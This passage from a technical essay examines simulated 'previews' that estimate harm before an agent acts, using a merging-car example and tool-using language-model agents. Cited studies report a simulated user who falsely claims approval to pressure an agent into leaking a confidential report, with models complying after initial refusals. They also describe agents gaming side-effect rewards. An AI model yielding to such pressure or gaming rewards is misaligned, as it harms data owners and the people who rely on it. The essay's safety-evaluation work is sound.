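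It makes sense to continue a rollout with the policy that will actually be in control. Hart and Knoll let the learned merging program drive through all five 0.2-second steps of its own preview. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) changes single actions in failed runs of language-model agents, then has the same model continue each run with the same sampling settings. Continuing with a more skilful policy makes the action look safer than it is. *XMind* counts an action as recoverable if either of two continuation policies avoids a crash. This rule also tends to overstate safety, because the real car would have to know in advance which policy to follow.

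Line 8 limits each of the other agents to what it could observe. In Weinberg's formal model, each agent has its own observation function and chooses its actions from the history of its own observations. B's driver can see A's indicator and position, but not A's plan. If the program passes the planned path to B's policy, B will brake before A has moved, and the merge will look safer than it is. Similarly, A's continuation policy must not have access to the driver's condition that the simulator drew in line 2, or A will avoid inattentive drivers in the simulation whose inattention it could not detect on the road.

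The check in line 10 should cover the whole rollout. Two simulated cars can overlap for half a second and then drive on, so checking only the final state would miss the crash.

### Choosing the baseline

Some harm would happen whatever the checked agent did. Suppose that in 5% of rollouts a lorry ahead sheds its load and A crashes whether it merges or waits. If merging now also causes a crash in 10% of the other rollouts, A crashes in 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5% of rollouts when it merges and 5% when it waits, so merging adds 9.5 percentage points to the crash risk.

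The baseline action should be simulated even if a record exists of what followed it, because one recorded outcome is a poor estimate of what an action usually leads to. Canale and Soulis, whose agents do office work for a simulated online shop, note that a corrected action might appear to rescue a failed run that would have succeeded on a second try anyway. They therefore run five continuations after the corrected action and five after the original one, and take the difference between the two success rates. Before the main test, they also restarted each of 65 successful runs five times from the first point where the agent was about to do something irreversible, repeating the original action. In 24 of the 65, at least two of the five restarts failed.

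Designers have to choose a baseline action, and "doing nothing" is ambiguous. Research on side effects, which tries to stop agents from disturbing things that are not part of their task, has examined several baselines. One is the state of the world when the agent was first switched on. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that this gives the agent an incentive to undo changes that other agents have made. Another is a world in which the agent never acted, which gives the agent a reason to cancel the results of its own work. In a standard example, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back to break, as it would have without the agent. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes a stepwise version, which removes that incentive by starting the comparison from the state just before each action.

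A preview that starts from the present state is stepwise in the same sense. The drawback is that once A has merged and a crash has become unavoidable, both branches of the next preview contain the crash, and the difference between them is 0. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) similarly argues that the stepwise comparison gives an agent no reason to repair delayed damage from its earlier actions. The preview therefore has to detect the harm before A takes the action that makes it unavoidable.

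Doing nothing may also be dangerous. A car on a motorway that does nothing will leave the road at the next bend, so even a reckless merge causes no additional harm compared with that baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests following the road as a better baseline for a car, but notes that such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, avoid the problem by requiring a default policy μ that the designer considers safe, such as braking as hard as possible. They let a function g measure how badly the agent violates a safety limit at each moment. It is positive when the agent is over the limit, for instance inside a wall, and negative when there is room to spare. If G is the worst value of g from now on (with later moments counting for less), their definition of harm is in essence

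harm = E[ max(0, G(learned policy) − max(0, G(μ))) ]

The default policy's outcome uses the same chance events as the learned policy's, such as the same slippery patch of road. Because of the inner maximum, the agent isn't penalised for leaving a smaller safety margin than the default policy, as long as its own outcome is safe. If braking would leave three metres to the wall and the learned policy leaves one, the harm is 0. The outer maximum stops cases where the learned policy did better than the default from offsetting cases where it did worse. If the only harm is a collision, the formula gives the share of cases in which the agent collides but would not have under the default policy.

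That share can differ from the difference between the two average risks. If there were no lorry, but waiting required A to slow down and the driver behind failed to notice this 10% of the time, merging and waiting would both carry a 10% risk, and the difference would be 0. But if the two drivers' attention is independent, in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of cases the merge would cause a crash that waiting would have avoided, and Vaskov and colleagues count those cases as harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a closely related definition that considers only the cases in which the baseline went well, so the figure here would be 0.09 / 0.9 = 10%. If merging were the default, waiting would be equally harmful. In a case like this, the verdict depends entirely on which action the designer called the default, and the plain difference seems the better guide to what A should do.

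Vaskov and colleagues use their definition to train agents rather than to check each action. On a simulated rover with uncertain grip, the version that penalizes the probability of harm caused harm in 2% of test runs, compared with 4% to 10% for six methods that do not compare with the default policy at each state. In a lorry-parking task, that version caused harm in 17% of runs and a version that penalizes severity did so in 11%, compared with 16% to 23% for the other methods. Both environments contain a single agent. If other agents were present, the default branch would also have to include their reactions, since a car that brakes hard affects whoever is behind it.

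Other agents can also hide harm from the comparison. Suppose two programs are both about to delete the same file, and if either one holds back, the other deletes it. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, measures the effect of suppressing one agent's action while all the others are free to re-execute and compensate. In this example, the effect is 0 for suppressing either program's action alone and 1 for suppressing both. Two separate previews, each with "do nothing" as the baseline, would therefore both find no added harm, even though the file would be deleted. This is a good reason for a preview to report the risk of the proposed action itself as well as the difference from the baseline, as line 11 does.

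Another branch can separate the harm that passes through other agents' responses. In this branch, which follows the scheme in *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), A waits, but B brakes as it would have if A had merged. If the car behind then hits B, the crash comes from B's response and not from A's position on the road. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) proves that one has to measure the rest of the effect in the opposite direction, from the proposed action back to the baseline, rather than simply take what is left after subtraction.

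### Branching from a stored snapshot

For agents that use software tools, the environment is also software, so a program can often save a snapshot and start new branches from it. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of long conversations between a simulated user and an agent with tools. In one example, the user asks the agent to send a confidential report to an outside consultant and falsely claims that management has approved it. The branch begins just before the agent shares the file. It keeps the same earlier messages, tool outputs and permissions, and changes only the next action. The agent might ask for valid approval, narrow the request, refer it to a human, or refuse.

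Asif and colleagues label each branch by how they obtained its result. In an executed branch, the environment ran from the snapshot. In a validated branch, a fixed rule or a check of the state was enough to determine the effect of the change. In an estimated branch, the result was inferred without a full run. They report the three kinds separately and do not treat an estimate as equal to an execution. This matters for previews because a validated branch may establish that the file stayed private at that step, but it doesn't show what the user would have tried next.

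The snapshot also has to be complete. Many frameworks undo an agent's changes to files but leave its programs running, and *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that the memory of those programs then no longer matches the files. Canale and Soulis's environment is deterministic, so they can rebuild a state by repeating all the recorded actions from the beginning. They check that every observation is byte-for-byte identical to the original before they change anything.

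Remote services are harder to restore than a local machine. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report about it. Restoring the local machine removes the report but leaves the corrections in the database. Their system therefore also records compensating actions, which reverse each remote change. It then tells the agent which state it has returned to, since the agent's history may describe changes that no longer exist. This works well for recovering from mistakes, but poorly for previews if other people use the same database, because somebody may read an altered record and act on it before the system reverses the change. A preview among other agents needs a separate copy of the service, with simulated users.

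### How many rollouts

If the true risk is p, the share of n independent rollouts that end in harm has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.1 and n = 200, the standard error is √(0.09 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of such previews will give an estimate within two standard errors of the true value, which is between roughly 6% and 14%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

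The formula doesn't help when none of the rollouts ends in harm, because the estimated risk and the estimated error are then both 0. The usual approach is to calculate an upper bound on the risk. If each rollout has probability p of ending in harm, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n at 95% confidence. So 200 harmless rollouts only show that the risk is below about 1.5%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

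For simulated cars, 3,000 rollouts may take little time. For tool-using agents, *DeltaBox* reports that restoring a snapshot of a whole virtual machine takes 0.12 to 0.7 seconds, so 3,000 restores in a row would take 6 to 35 minutes, not counting the agent's own actions. The method *DeltaBox* proposes aims to restore snapshots in milliseconds. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes how slow restores lead agents to try fewer alternatives.

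A single harmless run is weak evidence that a situation is safe. When Asif and colleagues ran each of their test set-ups once, GPT-4o, an older model, did something prohibited in 23% of them. When they ran each set-up ten times, it did so at least once in 51%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the safest model in this comparison, the figure rose from 3% to 11%. If every set-up had carried the same 23% risk, GPT-4o would have done something prohibited at least once in 1 − 0.77¹⁰ = 93% of them over ten runs. It must therefore fail often in some set-ups and hardly ever in others, so an average over many situations cannot replace rollouts from the situation at hand.

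### The same random draws in both branches

Line 3 draws the random numbers once, and both branches use them. If Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes of the proposed and the baseline action, the average difference over n pairs has the variance

(1/n) × [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)]

as Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) set out in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*. The covariance is 0 if the two branches use unrelated random numbers. It is positive if the same chance events tend to cause harm in both, and the comparison then becomes more precise at no extra cost.

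The lorry that sheds its load is such an event. The variances are 0.145 × 0.855 = 0.124 for merging and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for waiting, and the covariance is 0.05 − 0.145 × 0.05 = 0.043. The bracket comes to 0.171 with separate draws and 0.086 with shared draws. Sharing draws therefore halves the number of rollouts needed, because the event now occurs in both branches or in neither and cancels out of the difference. It gains nothing in the original example, where waiting never leads to a crash and so its outcome doesn't vary. Shared draws also don't make the estimate of the merge risk itself more precise, only the estimate of the difference.

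Programmers often try to get shared draws by giving both simulations the same seed, the number from which a random number generator computes its whole sequence. Buffalo and colleagues show why this can fail. The program takes numbers from the sequence in order, so if A merges and B's driver responds, it may use an extra number for the driver's reaction time. Every later event in that branch then gets the next number in the sequence, and a driver a mile away may change lanes in one branch but not the other, even though the merge had no effect on that driver. Buffalo and colleagues instead compute each number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "B's driver, reaction time, step 4", so that extra events in one branch don't change the numbers used for other events.

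Someone must still decide which events count as the same in both branches. Buffalo and colleagues consider a patient who sees a different health worker in each branch. The patient's luck in avoiding infection could be tied to the appointment, in which case it carries over between branches, or to that particular patient and worker, in which case it doesn't. The same question arises on the road as soon as the merge puts a different car behind A.

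Even perfectly labelled draws stop helping once the branches have drifted far enough apart. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, simulated an HIV prevention programme in a population that starts with 10,000 people, and compared matched draws with reusing the seed. Matching cut the number of simulations needed to estimate infections averted by a factor of 24 after 5 years, 2.3 after 20 years and 1.4 after 50 years. By then the programme had affected most of the population, so the two simulated worlds had few events in common. A large intervention makes the branches diverge sooner. In their vaccine example, matching reduced the number of simulations more than tenfold when 5% of people received the vaccine, but by only about 20% when 90% did. For A's merge, shared draws should help most before B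 reacts, and less as the cars behind B brake in turn.

### How far ahead to simulate

A short horizon misses delayed responses, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and running more rollouts doesn't help. If B would hit A two seconds after the merge begins, 3,000 harmless one-second rollouts bound only the risk of a crash within the first second. Conversations have the same problem. Asif and colleagues let the simulated user keep pressing after a refusal, and GPT-4o eventually did the prohibited thing in 27% of the conversations where it initially refused. A preview that stopped at the refusal would have recorded these conversations as safe.

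Errors accumulate over a long horizon because each simulated step starts from the result of the one before. If each step has a 1% chance of departing from what would really happen, 95% of rollouts are still accurate after 5 steps, but only 37% after 100. The share that correctly predict whether there is a crash may be higher, because some errors cancel and others don't affect that outcome. Long rollouts also take more computing time, so fewer can be run on the same computing budget.

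Vaskov and colleagues take a middle way. For the rover, they simulate the default policy for only five steps of half a second and then add a learned estimate V of the worst violation still to come. Working backwards from the last simulated state, they compute

V̂(sₜ) = max{ g(sₜ), γ[λ V̂(sₜ₊₁) + (1 − λ) V(sₜ₊₁)] }

where V̂ is the combined estimate and γ, a number below 1, discounts later violations. The weight λ sets how far to trust the simulated steps over the learned estimate. With λ = 0 only one simulated step counts. This extends the preview beyond its horizon at little cost, but among other agents the learned estimate would have its own weakness, because it reflects how the others behaved in the training data and may not fit the driver who is actually in the next lane.

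None of these choices can correct a wrong model. As Buffalo and colleagues note, repeating a simulation with new random numbers converges on the average of the simulator's own distribution. Suppose that 20% of drivers on this road are inattentive, but A's model uses a figure of 10%. With 200 rollouts, the estimated risk of merging is about 10%, give or take 4 percentage points. With 20,000, the estimate is still about 10%, now give or take 0.4, although the true risk is 20%.

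## Intervening on an action, observing it, and replaying the past

A learned simulator gets its figure for inattentive drivers from recordings of real traffic. The recorded drivers acted partly in response to the driver in the next lane, so a recorded merge is partly evidence about that driver. A's proposed merge provides no such evidence, because A chose it without knowing whether B's driver is attentive. A preview that treats the proposed merge like a recorded one can underestimate its risk by a factor of nine.

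### Selecting recorded merges and forcing new ones

Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 attempts to merge in front of a car like B, 900 with an attentive driver behind and 100 with an inattentive one. The merging drivers completed 720 (80%) of the merges in front of attentive drivers but only 8 (8%) of those in front of inattentive ones, because they broke off when the car behind did not slow. Those 8 merges ended in collisions.

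P(inattentive | merge completed) = 0.008 / (0.72 + 0.008) = 0.008 / 0.728 ≈ 0.011

A model that learns what usually accompanies a completed merge will estimate the risk at about 1.1%. But if A commits to the merge regardless of what B does, the risk is 10%, because committing doesn't make B's driver attentive. With a threshold of 5%, the gate would allow the merge based on the first figure and block it based on the second.

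The two calculations differ in one term. If k is the condition of B's driver, then

P(crash | merge) = Σ P(crash | merge, k) × P(k | merge)

P(crash | do(merge)) = Σ P(crash | merge, k) × P(k)

The first is a conditional prediction, in which the merge is also evidence about k. The second describes an intervention. The notation do(merge), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that something outside the recorded pattern sets the action, so the merge is not evidence about k. In a simulator that reproduced the recorded traffic, conditioning would mean running 1,000 attempts, discarding the 272 in which the merging car broke off, and counting crashes in the other 728. Intervening would mean making A merge in all 1,000 attempts and counting the crashes.

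More recordings don't help, because they only make the 1.1% more precise. The same selection also distorts the baseline. Of the 272 abandoned merges, 92 (34%) were in front of inattentive drivers. A preview that used those cases to forecast what happens when A waits would put A next to an inattentive driver more than three times too often.

The recorded drivers crashed in 8 of 1,000 attempts, so the risk of driving as they did is 0.8%, not 1.1%. The 0.8% applies to a car that will watch B and break off as reliably as they did. The 1.1% is useful to someone who hears that a merge went through and wants to know whether the driver behind was paying attention, which is a different problem from A's.

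### Forecasts that use the whole plan

Tolstaya and colleagues asked what B will do if A takes a given action, which sounds like a question about intervention. Their method, conditional behaviour prediction, uses a neural network trained on recordings equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. The network receives the scene and the complete future path of one car, and it forecasts the paths of the others over the next 15 seconds. During training, that future path was the one the car actually took, but they left it out of 5% of the examples so that the network could also forecast without it. Giving the network this path reduced the average error in the forecast positions by about 10%.

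Some of that improvement probably comes from real reactions, such as a car braking for another that cuts in, and some may come from the selection effect in the merging example. The test cannot separate the two because the recordings contain only paths that drivers chose with the other cars in view.

Tolstaya and colleagues also use the network to measure how much one car, A, influences another, B. They compare the forecast for B given A's path with the forecast for B without it, then average the difference over the paths A might take. This average is the mutual information between the two cars' futures, which is symmetric, so A's score for influencing B always equals B's score for influencing A. The score works for finding busy interactions in a large dataset, one of the uses they propose, but it can't show which driver reacted to which.

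Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that relying on such forecasts is risky for a planner. In their demonstration, two cars approach a crossing, each 15 metres away. The human's car travels at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, so the human should arrive first. The robot plans to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second and reach the crossing in about 1.75 seconds, just before the human would at a steady speed.

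In the simulated traffic that supplies the forecasts, both cars follow a standard model of human driving with some random variation, and the car due to arrive later slows down for the other. A robot car in that traffic would keep accelerating mainly when the human had already fallen behind. The conditional forecast therefore shows the human always yielding and no collisions. When Tang and colleagues forced the robot to carry out the plan in 10,000 simulated trials, the human sometimes did not yield and the cars sometimes collided. Even when the human yielded, they began braking much later than the conditional forecast indicated.

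They describe the conditional forecast as the behaviour of a driver who knows the robot's plan in advance, which is the same leak as passing A's planned path to B's policy in a rollout. If h stands for the human car's states and r for the robot's, the two forecasts over T steps are

p(h₁…h_T | r₁…r_T) = Π p(hₜ | h₀…hₜ₋₁, r₀…r_T)

p(h₁…h_T | do(r₁…r_T)) = Π p(hₜ | h₀…hₜ₋₁, r₀…rₜ₋₁)

with both starting states known. The first line holds for any probabilities. The second follows from the structure of the example once the robot no longer reacts to the human, and it uses the robot's states only up to the previous step. The human's position after one second can then no longer depend on what the robot does in the third.

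This can be tested with recordings alone. Tang and colleagues took Trajectron++, an existing predictor, and divided the robot's planned six seconds into three equal segments. They measured how much each segment improved the forecasts for the first two seconds, using Shapley values, which divide an improvement among inputs by testing every combination of them. Under an intervention, the second and third segments should contribute nothing. For position error at two seconds, the three segments contributed 0.0332, 0.0117 and 0.0109, so about 40% of the total came from robot motion that had not happened yet. When they blocked the one input channel that summarised the whole plan, the contributions of the second and third segments fell to zero.

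The faulty version would have looked better on the usual accuracy scores. Both versions had nearly the same distance errors, but the faulty one improved on a predictor without the plan by 13.4% on a likelihood score, compared with 4.8% for the corrected one. *MotionLM* (2023) reports a similar pattern. Accuracy rose by 3.7% when forecasts used only the other car's past motion at each step and by 8.2% when they used its whole future, both relative to forecasts that used neither. More than half of the larger gain therefore came from information that the driver being forecast could not have had. A developer who picks the predictor with the best score on recordings may be picking the one least suited to a preview.

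Researchers still give predictors the ego vehicle's future path. For instance, *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) produces a separate forecast for each candidate path. This becomes a fault if later parts of the path can affect earlier parts of the forecast.

### What a current planner does

*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) avoids this leak by generating the future in half-second steps. At each step, its predictor samples a short movement for every vehicle, based on what all of them have done so far. The planner then replaces the ego vehicle's movement with the planned one before the next step. The other vehicles therefore respond only to the part of the plan already carried out.

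The paper calls this "exact conditioning" on the plan, which seems to be the wrong name. Exact conditioning would also weight each simulated future by how likely a recorded driver would have been to make the planned moves in it. For completed merges, those weights are 0.8 with an attentive B and 0.08 with an inattentive one, and they reduce the 10% to 1.1%. Overwriting omits these weights, so it produces the interventional forecast. Tang and colleagues had noticed the same thing in earlier planners, whose designers forced the ego vehicle's actions as an approximation because exact conditioning was too hard to compute.

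A second difficulty comes from saving computing time. Distelzweig and colleagues forecast the others' reactions to only five rough plans, then adjust each plan in detail while keeping its forecast fixed. Suppose B slows for a gentle merge in the forecast. The adjustment could turn this into a sharp merge that uses the same gap, although nobody has forecast how B would respond to a sharp merge. The planner therefore penalises plans for moving away from the one behind the forecast. Without the penalty, the car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points on a set of difficult scenarios and by 6.7 on a set of 30 lane changes. (The second figure is only two scenarios.)

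The planner drops the penalty whenever the forecast for the rough plan ends in a collision. This lets it look for a way to avoid the collision, but it may then rely on a forecast of how other agents would react to a plan it has abandoned.

Forecasting how other vehicles would react to the plan helped mainly with getting through traffic. In the lane-change scenarios, replacing these forecasts with learned ones that didn't take the plan into account lowered the overall score by 4.4 points, mostly because the vehicle made less progress, and caused no additional at-fault collisions. In the difficult scenarios, the replacement made almost no difference.

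### Reasons that the recording leaves out

In the merging example, a step-by-step forecast gives the correct 10% because the recording includes B's speed. The recorded drivers broke off because B did not slow. When the simulator makes A carry on beside a car that has not slowed, the forecast of that car's next move already takes its failure to slow into account, so A's persistence adds no further information.

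Now suppose the recorded drivers decided before they moved, usually merging only after making eye contact. The recording contains positions and speeds but no faces. The percentages can stay at 80 and 8. A's first sideways movement is now evidence that B's driver is attentive, and the step-by-step forecast gives 1.1% again. The Shapley test does not detect the problem, because no information leaks back from A's later motion. Statisticians call the driver's attention a hidden confounder because it affects both what the merging car does and what happens next, but is missing from the data. Overwriting the ego vehicle's moves, as INTERACT does, can't remove it. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that conditioning a model on an action does not alone establish how the world would respond to an action nobody chose.

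The same fault can affect any model that predicts a sequence of actions and observations and also generates some of the actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Shaking the foundations* with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices correctly learns that opening a box leads to a prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random, treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with probability 1, although the correct probability is 1/2.

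Their second example shows how the error can build up. A gambler has five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the training data plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is the best one by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds should fall to a third, since 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3, so the two steps together double the odds after a loss. In two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues print, such a model settled on a wrong machine. In all three runs of a model that learned only from the payouts, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

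Ortega and colleagues apply this to language models, which read their own earlier output as part of the text they continue. A preview that uses a language model to simulate the other people could have the same problem. People who write "as agreed, I am sharing the file" have usually made an agreement, so if an agent writes it, the simulated colleagues may respond as though there had been one. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text makes the situation clear, and large otherwise.

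Including the hidden factor in the recording is one way to avoid the problem. The model can then learn B's response to a merge separately for attentive and inattentive drivers, and the preview can weight the two responses by 0.9 and 0.1. If an expert is available during training, another solution is to let the model act and have the expert say what the right action would have been. Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem, and they stress that solving it requires some assumption about the hidden factor, not more data.

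The most direct remedy is to set the action from outside and observe the response. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, did this with an agent that had learned to collect a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. During training, the reward was on the left whenever the floor was sand and on the right whenever it was grass. When the researchers only observed the agent, it went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was there, so it seemed to be following the reward. When they moved the reward independently of the floor, the probability fell to 0.536, because the agent had been following the floor. The equivalent for traffic would be to have cars merge at randomly chosen moments, which is possible in a simulator but hard to justify on a public road.

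### Replaying one particular case

Intervention concerns what will happen if A merges in a situation like this one. A strict counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one past case if A had acted differently and every chance factor had stayed the same. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call the first forward-looking and the second retrospective. In one of their medical examples, a patient took a drug and survived, and a doctor asks whether the patient would have survived without it.

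The calculation has three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction. Suppose A waited, nothing happened, and an engineer later asks whether merging would have led to a crash. A few seconds later, the recording shows B stopping promptly at a red light. Assume that attentive drivers always do this and inattentive ones do it half the time.

1. Abduction infers the hidden factors from the whole recording, including what happened after the decision. The probability that B's driver was inattentive falls from 0.1 to 0.05 / 0.95, about 5.3%.
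2. Action replaces A's waiting with a merge and changes nothing else.
3. Prediction runs the model forward with the inferred factors, which gives a 5.3% chance of a crash.

The 10% estimate made before the decision was still correct, because the red light came later. A preview also updates its estimates from what B has done so far, but it has no later events to use.

Abduction was easy because one hidden factor decided everything. It is much harder when each action's outcome has its own element of chance. Take the earlier variant in which merging and waiting each carry a 10% risk, and suppose that A merged and crashed. Whether waiting would have prevented the crash depends on how the two risks are related. If they come from two drivers whose attention is independent, waiting would have prevented it with probability 0.9. If both come from a patch of oil that A would have hit either way, waiting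 would not have prevented it. If the circumstances that make merging dangerous always make waiting safe, waiting would certainly have prevented it. All three models give a 10% risk for each action. No number of trials can distinguish them, because each trial shows the result of only one action.

Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. A program can draw an outcome by laying these probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picking a random point. Suppose outcome 2 occurred, so the point lay between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, that stretch of the line belongs to outcome 3. But if the programmer had laid outcome 4 before outcome 3, that stretch would belong to outcome 4. The order therefore changes which outcome the program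 says would have occurred in this case, even though it doesn't change the probabilities under either action.

An answer therefore requires an assumption about how the noise works. With only two actions and two outcomes, a common one is monotonicity, which says that an action that improves the chances overall never makes the outcome worse in an individual case. Oberst and Sontag extend this to more outcomes with a condition they call counterfactual stability. It allows the outcome to change only to one whose probability has risen by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. In their example this rules out outcome 3, whose probability fell while that of outcome 2 stayed the same. They also give a method that always meets the condition. It adds an independent random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and selects the outcome with the highest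 total. These assumptions are plausible, but they can't be tested with data.

### Which one a check needs

A check before acting needs the intervention, because the average risk of each action is enough to choose between them. The assumption about noise doesn't affect these averages. Oberst and Sontag prove a version of this for whole policies. If you work out the counterfactual result of a new policy for every recorded episode and average the results, you get the policy's ordinary expected result. Different assumptions about noise only change how much each episode contributes to the average.

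Some gates still depend on the noise. With both risks at 10%, the harm measure of Vaskov and colleagues is 9% for the two independent drivers, as before, but 0 for the patch of oil and 10% if merging and waiting are never dangerous together. A designer who uses this measure has to assume which chance events the two branches share, and it would be sensible to state that assumption.

A strict counterfactual is much easier to get in simulation. The program that Déletang and colleagues describe stores the random seed that fixes every chance event, so it can rewind an episode, change one step and rerun it with the same seed. This gives an exact answer about the simulated world, although the way the program assigns its random numbers is a choice of the kind Oberst and Sontag describe.

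*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explains why a vehicle acted as it did. A language model queries a driving simulator about what would have happened if, for example, a given vehicle had turned at step 40 or had not been there. The simulator goes back to the relevant moment, makes the change and simulates how the other vehicles respond. In one example, it removes a vehicle that had cut in, and the vehicle behind then stays in its lane, which suggests that the first vehicle caused the second to change lanes. The published algorithm has no abduction step, so what happened after the branching point does not affect the replay. Each replay is therefore an intervention at a past moment, despite the word "counterfactual" in the title, and the same method could run before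 an action is taken.

Strict counterfactuals are more useful for reviewing a check than for running one. Oberst and Sontag use them to find recorded patients who would supposedly have done much better under a learned treatment policy than they did under their doctors, so that specialists can examine those cases. In their simulated hospital, this exposed dangerous assumptions in a policy that had looked good on average. An engineer could review a gate the same way, starting with the blocked merges that, according to the model, were most likely to have been fatal.

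### How much of an effect passes through the others

The total effect of an action doesn't show which agent produced that effect. *Agent-Specific Effects* describes an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can override it. The system recommended treatment C, and the patient did badly. According to a simulation, the patient would probably have recovered if the system had recommended treatment E. That may be because E is the better treatment, or because the clinician would have rejected E and prescribed something else.

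To find out how much of the effect passes through the clinician, the method compares three worlds:

- In one, the system recommends E, and the simulation notes everything the clinician then does.
- In another, the system recommends C, as it really did.
- In the last, the system still recommends C and makes the same later recommendations as before, but the clinician acts as if the recommendation had been E.

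The clinician-specific effect is the probability of recovery in the last world minus the probability in the world where everyone acted as they really did. Suppose patients recover 60% of the time on C and 80% of the time if the system recommends E. If the clinician would have overridden E with another drug, the patient gets that drug in the last world too and recovers 80% of the time, so the effect is 20 percentage points, the whole improvement. If the clinician would have accepted E, there is no override to copy, so the patient gets C and recovers 60% of the time, and the effect is 0.

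Two worlds would be enough if the clinician responded only to the recommendation itself. But a clinician might ignore the recommendations and take over whenever the patient becomes critical. E would then affect the clinician's decisions only by changing the patient's condition. An older method, which switches off selected causal links, always gives 0 for such a clinician if it switches off the link from treatment to patient. The three-world method includes this response because it copies what the clinician would have done after E.

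In simulated sepsis cases that ended badly, the researchers selected alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. With the clinician's trust in the system set fairly high, close to 40% of the system's selected actions had a clinician-specific effect above 75 points. Judging the system by total effects would have meant blaming it in these cases for failing to trigger an override.

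When the outcome lies more than one step after the action, combining decisions from different worlds makes even the average version of the effect, which doesn't refer to any past case, depend on assumptions about noise. *Agent-Specific Effects* assumes that one can rank the possible results of each random draw so that a higher draw never produces a lower-ranked result. In a test with six agents moving through a graph, a wrong ranking sometimes caused large errors.

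For car A, B's apparent contribution depends on the direction of the comparison. If A waits and B brakes as though A had merged, with no car behind B, nobody crashes, so B's contribution appears to be 0. The held-still preview goes in the opposite direction, with A merging and B behaving as though A had waited. The risk is 1 in that preview and 0.1 in the reacting preview, and the difference means that B's response prevents a crash in 90% of cases.

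## Where the models of the other agents come from and how they fail

B's response prevents a crash in 90% of cases only because the example assumes that nine drivers in ten are attentive and that attentive drivers brake. A real preview can model B by running B's own program, if B has one, or by using rules that an engineer wrote by hand, a model learned from recordings, or several candidate policies weighted by how likely each one is. Some of these models underestimate how much B will accommodate other agents, and others overestimate it. Overestimating is more dangerous in a safety check because it lets unsafe actions through.

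### The other agent's own program

The best model of another agent is its actual policy. If B were a self-driving car with the same software as A, A could run a copy of that software in its preview. The copy would need B's version of the program, B's memory and B's view of the road. A has to work out B's view from its own sensors, so if A overlooks a lorry that hides A from B, the copy will give the wrong response even if the program is correct.

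Knowing another agent's program also doesn't help if something else controls that agent. When two airliners with TCAS are on course to collide, their units coordinate so one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. Each unit can rely on what the other advises, but the pilots decide whether to follow the advice.

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the last minute. Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet when their collision avoidance system, TCAS, told the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. At about the same time, according to the aviation safety site SKYbrary, the air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend. One of the Tupolev's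 pilots pointed out that TCAS said "climb", and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. Eight seconds before they collided at 34,890 feet, the Tupolev's TCAS told its crew to climb faster.

Under the straight-line projection that TCAS uses, either climbing or descending would have worked for each of two aircraft in level flight, as long as the other did not go the same way. The TCAS units had coordinated their advice to prevent that, but this did not determine how the crews flew. The last instruction to the Tupolev was to climb faster, although by then both aircraft were descending.

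TCAS was designed on the assumption that crews would comply. The BFU said it makes sense only if crews all over the world rely on it and follow its advisories. But FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators found the international rules in force in 2002 ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment manufacturers interpreted them differently. The BFU concluded that the only acceptable procedure was to obey the advisory at once and then report the manoeuvre to the controller. This corrects the mismatch by changing the pilots' behaviour to fit the model. That is reasonable where one set of rules can bind everyone, but car A can't set rules for B's driver, so its model has to allow for drivers who don't behave as expected.

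### Hand-written rules

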